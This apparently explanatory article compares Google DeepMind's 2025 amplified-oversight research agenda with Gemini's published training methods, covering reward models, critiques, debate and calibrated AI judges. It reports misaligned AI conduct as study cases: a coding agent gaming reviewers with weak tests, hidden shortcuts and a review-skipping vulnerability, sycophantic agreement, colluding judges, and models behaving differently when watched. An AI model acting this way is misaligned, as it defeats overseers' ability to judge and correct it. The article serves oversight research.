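# Google DeepMind's 2025 amplified oversight approach and what the Gemini reports say about training

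## The documents compared and how feedback trains a model

Amplified oversight means using AI to help a person judge an AI system's output as well as if that person understood all the reasons behind it and could reflect on it without limit. In April 2025 Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, made it the first step of its plan against misalignment, the risk that an AI system knowingly causes harm its developer did not intend. Google builds Gemini, the family of large language models behind its chatbot of the same name and the AI answers in its search engine. Gemini is trained partly on feedback. People and other models judge its answers, and training makes the answers they prefer more likely. DeepMind's plan aims to keep such judgements sound when the answers become too hard for people to judge alone. The sources for how Google currently obtains these judgements are its technical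 reports, model cards and safety reports on Gemini.

### The 2025 approach

The plan is a paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). In the accompanying post of 2 April 2025, *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, Dragan, Shah and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks.

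Shah and colleagues deal only with severe harm caused by people deliberately misusing AI or by misalignment. By severe harm, they mean incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity. This includes the permanent destruction of humanity but not a fatal self-driving car crash, since fatal crashes already happen regularly. They leave society to decide where to draw the line between these cases. They consider AI systems that match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, but not the new risks that a superintelligence might bring. They also exclude harm that an AI causes by honest mistake, which they expect ordinary safety engineering to handle, and harm that arises from many actors interacting with no single one at fault.

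Google DeepMind proposes two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train a model that pursues the intended goals. The second, in case the first fails, is to monitor the model and restrict it with security controls, much as a company guards against an untrustworthy employee. Amplified oversight is the first step in the first defence. The developer obtains good judgements of the model's outputs, trains the model on them, and then looks for unusual situations in which the model still needs judging. The order matters because a flaw in the judgements passes into everything trained on them.

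Shah and colleagues call all this a research agenda, and elsewhere a roadmap rather than a solution, with many problems still open. The paper does not describe how Google trains Gemini, and it does not commit Google to using amplified oversight or any other training method by any date.

The authors find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they want safety measures that a developer could put in place quickly at any time. They therefore concentrate on measures that fit easily into the current machine-learning pipeline, the sequence of data collection and training that laboratories already run. They think slower research, such as formal methods, is worth funding, but they do not focus on it. Because of this preference for measures that fit the pipeline, amplified oversight should have a recognisable place in the stages Gemini already goes through, which makes a comparison with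 Gemini reasonable.

The Gemini models of 2025 were arguably not the systems the paper is about. For models of that time, Shah and colleagues thought it enough to argue that the AI could not cause severe harm even if it tried, though they warned that this argument might soon stop applying. They also observed that AI systems had begun to produce answers that non-experts, people short of time and sometimes even experts found hard to follow, for instance on difficult science questions. This difficulty affects anyone who has to rate such answers, whether or not the model could cause severe harm, and Shah and colleagues saw it as a chance to start testing their methods.

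### The Gemini documents

Google's documents on Gemini differ a good deal in purpose. A technical report covers a whole family of models at length; in April 2025 Google wrote that it would publish one per family. A model card is a short overview of a single model or a few related ones. Safety reports deal mostly with tests for severe risks, which Google carries out under its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of protocols for spotting dangerous capabilities. There are also blog posts and an explainer for users. In order of date, the relevant ones are:

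- December 2023: *Gemini* by the Gemini Team (2023), the technical report on Gemini 1.0.
- March 2024: *Gemini 1.5* by Georgiev, Dean and Vinyals (2024) and the rest of the Gemini Team, the technical report on the 1.5 models.
- 25 July 2024 (last update): Google's *An overview of the Gemini app*, a plain-language explainer.
- 16 April 2025: Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), which contains the statement about one technical report per family.
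- 17 June 2025: Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on the 2.5 models and on the earlier 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite.
- 1 August 2025: Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, for a variant aimed at hard reasoning problems.
- 18 November 2025: Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025). A safety report, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), appeared the same month.
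- 19 February 2026: Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), which refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the training data.
- 21 July 2026: a summary of Gemini's training data, in which Google (2026) answers set questions about the kinds of data and their sources.
- 30 September 2026: Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, a blog post announcing the first Gemini 4 model.
- October 2026: Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), more than ninety pages long. On 13 October came a blog post on the same subject by Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, and Google dates Argon's model card to that day as well.
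- 28 October 2026: Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, a blog post announcing what Google calls its strongest model.

Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index with entries up to 5 November 2026, has no card for Carbon. It has cards for several smaller models between 3.1 Pro and Argon, from Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026 to Gemini 3.8 Flash in September.

Anca Dragan and Raluca Ada Popa, who wrote the Argon safety post, also co-wrote the 2025 paper. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro card links to the paper, but to explain its "safety buffer" rather than anything about feedback. The safety buffer is the practice of testing models often enough that none should reach a dangerous level of capability between two tests.

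### One prompt through training

Training consists of pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. The invented prompt "Is it safe to take ibuprofen after a few glasses of wine?" can illustrate each stage. A refusal would fail the user because a useful answer exists, but a careless answer could violate Google's safety policies, which prohibit medical advice that contradicts scientific or medical consensus.

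In pretraining, Google trains the model on a huge collection of web pages, code, images, audio and video, and the model learns to predict what comes next. In Google's example, "jelly" is more likely than "shoelace" to follow "peanut butter and". For the ibuprofen question, the collection may well include both medical leaflets and bad advice from forums, and the model picks up the patterns of both. Nobody judges the model's answers at this stage, but Google does filter the documents for quality, using simple rules and classifier models, and removes material likely to lead to answers that violate its policies.

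A model fresh from pretraining continues text, so it may follow the question about ibuprofen with another question, as a web page might. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to answer by imitating chosen example responses. According to Google's 2024 explainer, experts either write these examples or review ones that a model generates. The Gemini 2.5 report describes how Google makes examples for safety. It collects difficult prompts, partly by using models to probe Gemini for weaknesses and partly from people's conversations with it. If Gemini needlessly refuses the ibuprofen question, Google treats the refusal as a fault, just as it does a breach of policy. To produce a better response, it combines human revision with automatic recipes "loosely inspired by" Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a model criticises and rewrites answers according to written principles. The improved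 response then becomes an example to imitate. SFT therefore already relies on both human and AI judgement about which responses are wrong and what should replace them.

Shah and colleagues point out that imitation is limited because good examples are costly to write and an example on its own doesn't show how one answer compares with another. Judging an answer is usually quicker than writing one, so developers have the model write several answers and ask raters, people paid to judge or compare responses, which they prefer. One answer to the ibuprofen question might say only "yes", another might warn that the combination raises the risk of stomach bleeding, and a third might only tell the user to see a doctor. The rater's preference for the second answer is the most direct use of human judgement in the process.

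Raters cannot read the vast number of answers that the next stage produces, so Google trains a reward model, a separate model that learns from the raters' choices to predict which answers people would prefer. The Gemini 2.5 report calls it the Data Reward Model (DRM). Shah and colleagues describe the general problem as one of a fixed supervision budget, in which money for raters, computing power for AI judges and the quality of rater feedback are all limited. A reward model helps because approximating a rater's judgement takes fewer resources than collecting one.

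In reinforcement learning, the model answers the ibuprofen question many more times, and each answer gets a score. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For Gemini 2.5, Google combines the DRM's score with that of a Critic, a prompted model that grades answers against a written rubric. It calls the combination reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback, or RL*F. As Google describes it, raters don't score these answers themselves, but their judgement influences the scores through the DRM. The Critic needs no preference data, so its grades depend on its rubric and the model itself. Google also used verifiable rewards, which are scores that a fixed check can compute. A unit test can check whether a program returns the right output, but no check that simple can grade advice about ibuprofen and wine.

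Reinforcement learning trains a model to score highly, but the score is only as good as the judgements behind it. If raters regularly overlook a certain kind of error, the reward model learns not to penalise it, and the finished model may learn that such errors do not lower its score. This is one form of specification gaming, in which a model scores well by means its designers did not intend, and it is the source of misalignment that amplified oversight is supposed to remove.

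Google's later documents follow the same outline. In November 2025 Google listed SFT and reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback among the safety measures for Gemini 3 Pro, and its July 2026 summary still lists instruction-tuning data, reinforcement-learning data and human-preference data.

How much each stage contributes is not obvious. Google reports that it used more computing power on reinforcement learning for Gemini 2.5, which might suggest that the scores came to matter more. But *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a later informal research update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, points to SFT as the more important stage for safety behaviour. The team took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, gave them SFT on Gemini's own mixture of examples, and compared them with the production models. The tests covered ethical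 dilemmas, needless refusals, unsafe answers, cheating on a programming task, and behaviour on 50,000 anonymised user prompts. The researchers were surprised by how similar the two sets of models were.

The team confines the finding to Gemini and warns that later versions may differ. AI judges did much of the scoring, and the team expects many false alarms among the results on user prompts. The tests covered behaviours like refusing and cheating, but not the subtle errors that a person would miss, which amplified oversight is meant to catch. Still, the finding comes from a direct comparison on production models, and it means that the judgements behind the SFT examples deserve as much attention as the raters' comparisons. Where a model wrote the SFT examples, any feedback that had shaped that model may also have influenced them.

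### Which judgement the 2025 approach would improve

Shah and colleagues consider amplified oversight unnecessary where a program can verify the result or where people can easily demonstrate what they want. Raters need help when they have to compare answers and cannot tell which is better. A rater can look up the answer to the question about ibuprofen and wine, but when comparing two redesigns of a bank's payment software, each thousands of lines long, the rater may choose the one with the tidier explanation. In such cases, the 2025 approach would have an AI point out the flaws before the rater decides.

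The approach also applies to models that judge in people's place. Shah and colleagues treat reward models and prompted AI judges as substitutes for a more reliable judgement that takes more resources to obtain, and they want such a substitute to request guidance when it is uncertain. For Gemini, this means checking whether Google's raters see AI-generated help before they choose between answers, and whether some better-informed human judgement underlies the grades of the DRM and the Critic.

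One sentence in the Gemini 2.5 report may describe amplified oversight. Google writes that a key focus has been "leveraging the model itself to assist" in supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning, to make quality control more efficient and nuanced. This would be amplified oversight if the model shows raters the mistakes in an answer, but the sentence could equally mean that the model removes poor training examples before any rater sees them, which would not qualify.

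## What amplified oversight requires

That sentence in the Gemini 2.5 report may or may not describe amplified oversight, depending on how strictly one defines the term. Developers use models to help with feedback in many ways, and much of that help has little to do with what Shah and colleagues meant. Their definition is demanding, and Google DeepMind has not replaced it. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) still called the 2025 paper the best place to read about their team's overall vision. Researchers elsewhere mostly say "scalable oversight", and Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, who work on the problem at Google DeepMind, treat the two names as equivalent.

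### The judgement of a fully informed person

Amplified oversight deals with one input to an AI system and one output at a time. Shah and colleagues say the ideal judge of that pair would understand all the AI's reasons and have unlimited ability to reflect. No real rater meets either condition, so a method has to lead a person with limited time and knowledge to the verdict the ideal judge would give.

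"Reasons" here means any factors behind the output that lie in the AI or its training and that the AI could in principle predict, including factors it cannot put into words. A factor counts if researchers could train a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity) to detect it. Shah and colleagues describe an experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which users asked a model to comment on an argument and mentioned whether they liked it. The model's verdict agreed with the user's 80% of the time. A rater who saw only one of the model's comments might find it sensible, but would mark it down if they also knew that the model had taken its verdict from the user's opinion.

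The definition does not cover facts that the AI had no access to. For example, an AI might joke about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral. Shah and colleagues class this as a mistake, and even a judge with perfect insight into the AI would not have caught it.

Raters who don't know the AI's reasons can also reject good outputs. Dragan and colleagues give the example of Move 37, a move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used. Even Go experts did not realise at first how good it was. If AlphaGo's training had depended on their ratings, it would probably have discouraged the move.

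The condition about reflection covers cases where someone knows every relevant fact but still approves an answer they would reject after more thought, perhaps because they are tired or the answer flatters them.

### Why it addresses specification gaming

Both conditions come from a more ambitious principle that Shah and colleagues call informed oversight. If people knew everything that an AI "knew" when it produced its outputs, and always correctly endorsed those outputs, they could rule out misalignment altogether. Amplified oversight requires this only for a single input and output, which is more manageable but does not rule out misalignment altogether.

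The gap concerns goal misgeneralisation, the other source of misalignment besides specification gaming. A model may learn an unintended goal that fits all its training feedback and leads to bad outputs only in new situations. Shah and colleagues illustrate both sources with an AI that writes code. Human programmers review its changes, and it earns a reward for each one that goes live. The AI learns to write mediocre tests that its code passes easily, and to take shortcuts where the reviewers are unlikely to notice. This is specification gaming, because the reviewers approve code they should have sent back. If another AI shows them the shortcut, the reviewers can reject the change, and the first AI earns no reward for it.

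Even if the reviewers judge every change perfectly, the AI could learn either to write good code or to get its changes accepted, because both goals would earn the same reward. The difference appears only when the developers come to trust the AI and give it more permissions. In the example, the AI then pushes through a change with a vulnerability that lets it skip later reviews. Better feedback on the earlier changes would not have helped, since none of them gave the AI this opportunity.

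In the ideal case, a judge who understood all the AI's reasons would probably have noticed the wrong goal in the very first change. Shah and colleagues nevertheless leave the problem to a later step, robust training, in which the model is trained on unusual situations. Someone has to judge what the model does in those situations, so robust training needs amplified oversight too. But a statement that Google trains Gemini on adversarial prompts is evidence only of robust training, unless Google also explains how it judged the responses.

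### A contract too long to read

The main example in the 2025 approach is an AI that drafts complex legal contracts. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to check whether a contract of several thousand pages achieves what the client wanted, so even one rating would be prohibitively expensive. Shah and colleagues suggest training a second AI to point out flaws. The second AI only needs to pick out a few lines, and a person can quickly judge whether they are a flaw given what the client intended.

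To fill in the example with invented details, suppose a company is buying a factory and wants the seller to pay for any pollution discovered later. Page 40 makes the seller liable for all "environmental losses". Page 1,900 defines these as losses reported within twelve months of the sale. A lawyer who reads page 40 and skims the rest may well approve the contract. If the second AI finds the two passages and puts them side by side, the lawyer sees the problem within a minute. The lawyer still makes the decision, using knowledge of the client's wishes that isn't in the contract.

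Approving a contract is harder than rejecting one. A single serious flaw justifies a low rating, but a high rating requires that there be no serious flaws, which nobody can show in a few lines. The lawyer has to infer that there are none from the second AI's failure to find any. That inference is only as good as the second AI's skill at searching and its incentive to report what it finds. The incentive is strong if the AI is rewarded for exposing flaws, but if it is rewarded for pleasing the lawyer, it may report that all is well instead.

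### From automatic checks to recursive help

Shah and colleagues order the methods so that each one responds to a difficulty the previous one leaves. They start with tasks that need no amplified oversight, because good examples are easy to find or a program can check the result. For instance, a program can confirm that every cross-reference in the factory contract leads to an existing clause, but not that the contract protects the buyer.

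Developers use human ratings where there is no such check and writing good examples costs too much. Shah and colleagues compare the difference between writing answers and judging them to the difference between P and NP in complexity theory. P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP those whose solutions it can check quickly. But some problems have solutions that a computer can't check quickly, and some AI outputs are likewise too difficult for people to evaluate.

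People disagree about how soon this will matter. Rohin Shah told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that produces a podcast, that the prospect of superhuman models making arguments people struggle to follow was a main reason for worrying about misalignment in the first place. Speaking in a personal capacity in December 2025, Shah thought this was basically not yet true of AI systems, and concluded that the success of alignment methods on those systems was little evidence about the harder problem to come. This also means that little can be inferred if Google rated its 2025 models' answers in a fairly ordinary way.

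The next step is to show raters critiques written by an AI. Shah and colleagues cite two studies in support. Saunders and colleagues trained a language model on human-written critiques, and the model's critiques helped people and other models find problems in texts such as summaries. McAleese and colleagues trained models to write critiques that point out bugs in model-written code, and raters who had these critiques caught more bugs than raters who did not. But a critique can be wrong, and the rater may be unable to tell. For example, the second AI might object to a clause of the factory contract by citing a court ruling that the lawyer has never heard of.

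Alongside these critiques, Shah and colleagues mention Constitutional AI, the Anthropic method that loosely inspired some of Gemini's safety training. It is an awkward fit because its critiques can be used in training without a rater reading them. People write the principles, but they may write them badly, or the model may misapply them. Elsewhere, the paper describes Constitutional AI as an inexpensive way to approximate oversight, which is probably the more useful description for Gemini.

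If raters cannot judge a critique, another AI can criticise the critique. This leads to debate, in which two copies of an AI point out flaws in each other's answers before a human judge. In the contract case, one copy could reply that a higher court overturned the ruling, and the other would have to answer that. The judge follows only one line of argument, but a good debater must be ready for any line its opponent might take. In theory, this greatly extends what the judge can check. According to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), debate can certify answers to exactly the problems in PSPACE, those solvable with a reasonable amount of memory however long they take, if the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the size of the question.

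Debate relies on lies being harder to get away with than to refute, and researchers are still working out when that holds. Judging a debate is also more demanding than just choosing the better answer, because the judge must weigh opposing arguments. Debate's advantage may also shrink as the debaters improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of oversight methods across four games. Debate did best at a given gap in ability, but every method's success rate fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

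Recursive schemes divide the work instead. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by combining answers to easier ones, which builds up a training signal for problems the person could not have judged directly. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines Amp(M) as the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. In the imitative version, the developer trains M to imitate the answers of Amp(M), then repeats the process, so the human works with a better assistant each time. Recursive reward modelling trains agents on human feedback for simpler tasks, then uses those agents to help with harder ones.

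Both schemes need someone to divide the problem well. If one assistant checks the liability clauses of the factory contract and another checks the definitions, each may report that its part is in order, and both may miss a flaw that shows only when someone reads page 40 and page 1,900 together. In iterated amplification the human at first has to combine the answers, and in recursive reward modelling the developer has to decide which simpler tasks to train the helpers on.

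Methods higher on the ladder aim at harder problems, but they have not necessarily been shown to work. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), which covers debate and recursive reward modelling, calls it premature to rank such methods for AI agents in production. Shah and colleagues plan to focus on debate because of its theoretical properties and because researchers can now use language models to test parts of it.

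### Cheaper judges that ask when unsure

Any of these methods would take too many resources to apply to every output of a large model in training, and especially after release. Shah and colleagues therefore want to hand most of the judging to AI systems that use fewer resources. They call all of these systems "judges", including reward models and prompted language models in training and monitors after release.

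A modest amount of expensive oversight is probably enough to keep a model from causing harm in the average case, but it may miss rare failures. These cheaper AI judges can look at far more situations, though they will often be weaker than the model they judge and less accurate than the oversight they replace.

In Shah and colleagues' approach, an AI judge can ask for further guidance when a case is too hard, but amplified oversight "must instead reliably produce an overall judgment", since there is nothing more reliable to pass the case on to. Suppose a training run produces a million answers and the AI judge is unsure about one in a thousand. It scores 999,000 by itself and passes on the remaining thousand, which people judge with the help of critiques or a debate. After release, Dragan and colleagues want a monitor to reject an action or flag it for review when it is unsure whether the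 action is safe.

This only works if the AI judge reports high uncertainty when it is likely to be wrong. Shah and colleagues ask for calibrated uncertainty, measured against the most reliable oversight available. If a calibrated judge gives each of a hundred answers an 80% chance of being acceptable, people with the best available help should accept about eighty of them. In principle, a judge trained on the right examples with a suitable loss function becomes calibrated as a by-product. General-purpose language models that are only prompted to act as judges do not, and their reports of their own uncertainty are unreliable. A misaligned model poses a further difficulty because it may detect that it is being judged and behave differently.

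AI judges can also be misaligned. Shah and colleagues worry about collusion, in which a judge deliberately fails to flag bad behaviour by the model it oversees. They think testing is a good defence, because a colluding judge has to ignore bad behaviour consistently. If it flags a certain kind of bad behaviour even half the time, that will probably still be enough to train the model out of it. Developers can therefore plant synthetic failures that closely resemble real outputs and check that the judge flags them.

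Whether Google uses amplified oversight therefore depends on more than the accuracy of a grader such as the Gemini Critic. It also depends on which more reliable judgement the grader approximates and what happens to the cases it cannot decide. The same is true of a reward model, which approximates unaided human judgement if Google's raters worked without help when they made the choices it was trained on.

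### Human bias and reasons without words

Amplified oversight reduces hard questions to easier ones, but Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people may be systematically biased even on fairly simple questions. In one well-documented example, reward models tend to give longer answers higher scores whether or not they are better. Raters may have been rewarding informative answers, which happen to be longer, and the reward model may have learned to reward length instead. Raters may also simply like long answers, especially when they are tired or cannot assess the content. Either way, reinforcement learning can exploit the preference. People also tend to favour answers that agree with their beliefs, which may be why reward models give sycophantic answers higher scores.

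Shah and colleagues suggest either avoiding situations in which people are extremely biased or modelling the bias and correcting the ratings for it. If raters favour longer answers, for example, a developer could estimate how much length raises a rating regardless of quality and subtract that amount, though this risks removing some credit for being informative. Developers can only correct for biases they have noticed, and Shah and colleagues expect that new ones may become relevant as the rating task gets harder.

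Their other main worry is that an AI may have good reasons that nobody can put into words. Most methods of amplified oversight rely on explanations or arguments, but a model may act on statistical patterns in a huge dataset, or on a concept that has no short description in ordinary language. Suppose the contract-drafting AI leaves out a common clause because contracts with that clause have tended to end in court, for a mixture of causes that it cannot summarise. The lawyer sees a missing clause and no argument for leaving it out. Marking the contract down may punish a good decision, while approving it means trusting the AI before the judgement has justified that trust. The definition includes these reasons too, so a complete method would have to take them into account. Shah and colleagues hope that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, will one day give overseers such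 information, but they say it has not yet done so.

Another option, called weak-to-strong generalisation, is to accept that human feedback is flawed and change the training so that the model learns the right behaviour from it anyway. Shah and colleagues are more hopeful about improving the feedback, because they doubt that anyone can yet control a model's generalisation well enough to rely on this approach.

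### Tests for what Google discloses

Nobody can measure a judgement directly against the ideal in the definition, because that would take the fully informed person whom the definition imagines. One can still ask whether a method moves a real judgement towards the ideal, and whether there is any reason to expect it to keep doing so. The definition and its difficulties suggest three tests for any method that Google describes:

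1. Does AI help improve a human judgement?
2. Does the help expose flaws that the human would miss?
3. Is there reason to think that honest help wins over misleading help?

Amplified oversight requires human judgement, but a person doesn't have to make every judgement. Shah and colleagues generally keep people involved in training, evaluation and monitoring, but they let people delegate some judgements as they come to trust the AI, and they leave the exact arrangement open. Similarly, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* lets the model take the human's place in Amp(M) some of the time. A score that no person has looked at can therefore meet the requirement if it comes from a model that imitates judgements people made with AI help, but not if it comes from a model that grades answers by a rubric without relying on such judgements.

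The AI's help must also improve the rater's judgement. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a fact-checking experiment in which raters became more accurate with an AI assistant, but relied on it too much when it showed its explanation, confidence and verdict. Their trust was more appropriate when it showed only search results and evidence.

Exposing flaws that the human would miss is a narrower requirement. A tool that sorts a lawyer's queue or corrects the spelling in a contract saves effort and may make the ratings more accurate, but it does not lead the lawyer to page 1,900. The comparison by McAleese and colleagues is good evidence here because it shows how many bugs raters catch with and without the critiques.

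To establish that an AI's help is honest, Shah and colleagues require "good reasons to believe" that a method correctly extends human oversight to situations people cannot directly understand. They contrast this with simply having an AI explain its outputs, which may produce convincing explanations in bad faith. An AI assistant could improve ratings and find hidden flaws for as long as it had nothing to gain by misleading anyone, so passing those two tests does not show that its help is honest.

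*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments in which judges were less accurate with a single AI adviser that had to argue for the wrong answer half the time than with a debate. In experiments with human advisers, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. Debate can still mislead a human judge, since the framing of truthful evidence can also steer their decision, as *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out.

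A full safety argument would need much more. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) rests on four claims: that the AI has become good at debate, that being good at debate means being mostly honest, that the AI will not become significantly less honest after release, and that some errors are tolerable in its use. It would be unreasonable to expect all of this from a model card, but a description of the help raters receive could pass the test by reporting something more modest, such as a second model rewarded for exposing the first, or a trial in which the assistant tried to mislead the raters.

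Whether a method qualifies as amplified oversight is separate from whether Google uses it. The public evidence of use falls on a four-step scale, from strongest to weakest:

- Described in production training: Google states that it used the method to train a Gemini model it released.
- Described only in evaluation: Google states that it used the method to test a Gemini model, but not to train one.
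- Published research only: Google's researchers have published work on the method without reporting its use in a released model. Experiments on Gemini belong here too, unless Google says that the results went into the product.
- Not mentioned: neither the Gemini documents nor Google's published research describes the method.

The ambiguous sentence in the Gemini 2.5 report puts some form of AI help on the top step, but not amplified oversight.

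A clear case on the top step would be unusual in the industry. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. That claim depends heavily on what counts as a protocol, since a company could show its raters AI-written critiques without calling this a protocol or mentioning it. The lower steps also depend on what Google chooses to publish. In July 2026, Shah and Farquhar wrote that their amplified oversight team was putting most of its effort into debate experiments, which had not yet been published.

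## Human preference data and the reward model

If Google shows its raters AI-generated assistance, that assistance affects Gemini mostly through the reward model. The effect of better-informed choices would depend on how the reward model turns choices into scores.

### From choices to scores

Developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. The Gemma Team's *Gemma* (March 2024) suggests that Google used it for Gemini. The report describes Gemma, a family of small open models that Google DeepMind built from the research and technology behind Gemini. Gemma's developers had people choose between responses and used the Bradley–Terry model to fit a reward function to their choices, "similarly to Gemini". That remark concerns the Gemini of early 2024, and Google's later description of the DRM gives no formula. The standard version is probably still a fair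 guide to what Gemini's reward model learns, but Google may have changed the details.

The reward model gives each answer a single number, r. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two of these numbers into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any difference between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1, and equal scores give 50%. Suppose answer A warns that ibuprofen and wine together raise the risk of stomach bleeding and scores 1.2, while answer B only tells the user to see a doctor and scores 0.4. The difference is 0.8 and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the formula predicts that raters will choose A about 69% of the time. Adding 10 to both scores would not change this prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between them.

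Training finds the scores by reducing a loss. For each comparison, the loss is:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

With scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the loss is about 0.37 if the rater chose A and about 1.17 if the rater chose B. A surprising choice therefore changes the scores more. The pull on the gap between the two scores equals the probability the formula gave to the opposite choice, so each choice of A widens the gap with a pull of 0.31 and each choice of B narrows it with a pull of 0.69. If raters choose A in 69 comparisons out of 100, the pulls cancel (69 × 0.31 = 31 × 0.69) and the gap stays at 0.8.

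In other words, training moves the scores towards whatever values reproduce the raters' choices. The loss contains no other measure of quality.

The formula also doesn't capture why raters disagree. A 69% share could come from raters who all find the decision close, or from a group in which 69% are certain about A and 31% are certain about B. The difference matters when the minority knows more. In an invented example, raters compare two versions of a bank's payment software, and version A looks tidier but has a security flaw. Nine raters in ten miss the flaw and choose A, while the tenth sees it and chooses B. The gap that best fits these choices is log 9, or about 2.2 in favour of the flawed version. Hiring more raters like these would only make the estimate of 2.2 more precise. But if an AI critique helped eight raters in ten to see the flaw and choose B, the gap would become about −1.4,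 and reinforcement learning would start to discourage the flaw instead of encouraging it.

### How a taste for length enters the reward

The same formula can be applied to length bias, one of the biases that worry Shah and colleagues. If raters compare two equally accurate answers, one twice as long as the other, and choose the longer one 60% of the time, the formula makes each doubling of length worth about 0.41. If 69% of raters prefer an accurate answer to an equally long one with a certain error, avoiding that error is worth 0.8.

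If the reward model extends the pattern to much longer answers, an answer eight times as long gains about 1.2, which more than makes up for the error. Reinforcement learning can then raise the score by making answers longer without fixing the error, even though no rater has chosen such an answer.

The reward model may have extrapolated too far, since raters who saw an answer eight times as long might well hate it. New comparisons that include very long answers would correct this. A separate fault is that the raters really do prefer moderately longer answers, and new comparisons by the same raters would only confirm that preference.

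Google's Gemini 1.0 report, first published in December 2023, describes an iterative process suited to the first fault. Reinforcement learning keeps pushing the boundaries of the reward model, which Google keeps improving through evaluation and new data. The second fault remains unless the raters get better at judging.

As another safeguard against reward hacking, also called specification gaming, Gemma's developers used a high-capacity model as an automatic rater to compare Gemma's answers with those of baseline models. If the reward rises but the automatic rater's ratings do not improve, developers have reason to doubt the reward. However, the team used similar model judges to choose its fine-tuning data, and aligned those judges with human preferences through several techniques, including rubrics. If a judge also shared the human raters' preference for length, it would rate the longer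 answers highly too.

### Preference data for Gemini 1.0 and 1.5

For Gemini 1.0, Google asked raters which of several candidate responses they preferred and collected their feedback on individual responses, covering creativity, safety, factuality and other criteria. Google found that the usefulness of the data depended greatly on which prompts it selected and how it sampled the candidates. This fits the formula, because when two candidates are nearly identical, raters split evenly and the reward model learns almost nothing about what raters value.

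Google wanted the rewards to "align with human preferences as closely as possible". Taken literally, this goal would be met by a reward model that perfectly reproduced the raters' taste for length. The 2025 approach has a different goal. Shah and colleagues want to approximate the preferences of someone who understands all the reasons behind an answer, so a close fit to real raters helps them only to the extent that those raters judge well.

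Google also collected preferences about safety. It listed about 20 types of harm, including unfounded medical advice, and used failures it had already observed to help choose prompts and responses. It added these preferences to the rest of the overall reward model's training data, so a single score had to reflect both how safe and how helpful an answer was. For the ibuprofen question, the balance between a cautious refusal and a useful answer would depend on the raters' choices and on how much of each kind of data Google included.

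A test of image understanding gives some direct evidence that this stage made a difference. Google compared a version of Gemini Pro trained with both SFT and reinforcement learning from human feedback to one trained only with SFT. Human raters favoured the first by an average of 0.22 points on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5. This is good evidence that people liked the answers better, but weaker evidence that the answers were better, because human preferences had also trained the reward model. If the raters in the test and the raters who supplied the training data both liked long answers too much, some of the gain could come from length alone. Google's automatic evaluation models for Gemini 1.0 could have had the same problem, since Google built them to imitate human preferences.

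Google continued to use human preference data for Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 2.5. In its June 2025 report on Gemini 2.5, Google writes that, "like Gemini 1.5", the newer models were post-trained (trained after pretraining) on vetted instruction-tuning data, along with human preference and tool-use data.

Most of the changes Google says it made after announcing Gemini 1.5 concern how it used the data. It says it used the model for quality control, devoted more computing power to reinforcement learning, made the algorithm more stable over long runs, and focused on verifiable rewards and "model-based generative rewards". Both kinds of reward add automatic judgement to raters' preferences. None of the listed changes is explicitly about what raters see or how well they understand the answers.

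Google cites LMArena scores as evidence that these changes, along with other improvements, worked. LMArena is a public website where visitors choose between the answers of two unnamed models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 122 points higher there than Gemini 1.5 Pro. LMArena's Elo scale follows the same curve as the Bradley–Terry formula in different units, and a 122-point lead means winning about 67% of votes, ignoring ties. But an error that visitors don't notice doesn't lower a model's score, so the result has little bearing on the cases amplified oversight is for.

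### The Data Reward Model step by step

Google explains the DRM in the part of the Gemini 2.5 report about safety training. The process starts with prompts from exchanges between people and a model or between models. Google tries to make the prompts cover both its safety policies and the ways people use Gemini. In the running example, a user might ask the original question about ibuprofen and wine, and a model probing Gemini might ask whether a heavy drinker can take the maximum dose every day. Using models this way lets raters see answers to a wider range of questions, including some that nobody on the team would have thought of.

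For each set of prompts, Google uses what it calls custom data generation recipes to obtain a representative sample of model responses. This makes sense because the DRM will later score ordinary responses in large numbers, but it is less suitable for rare faults. If one response in 10,000 contains a dangerous and well-hidden error, a sample of 50,000 will include only about five, and raters may miss some. Shah and colleagues suggest planting synthetic failures to test AI judges, and planted failures could also make rare faults more common in the training data. Google does not explain its recipes, so they may already include something similar.

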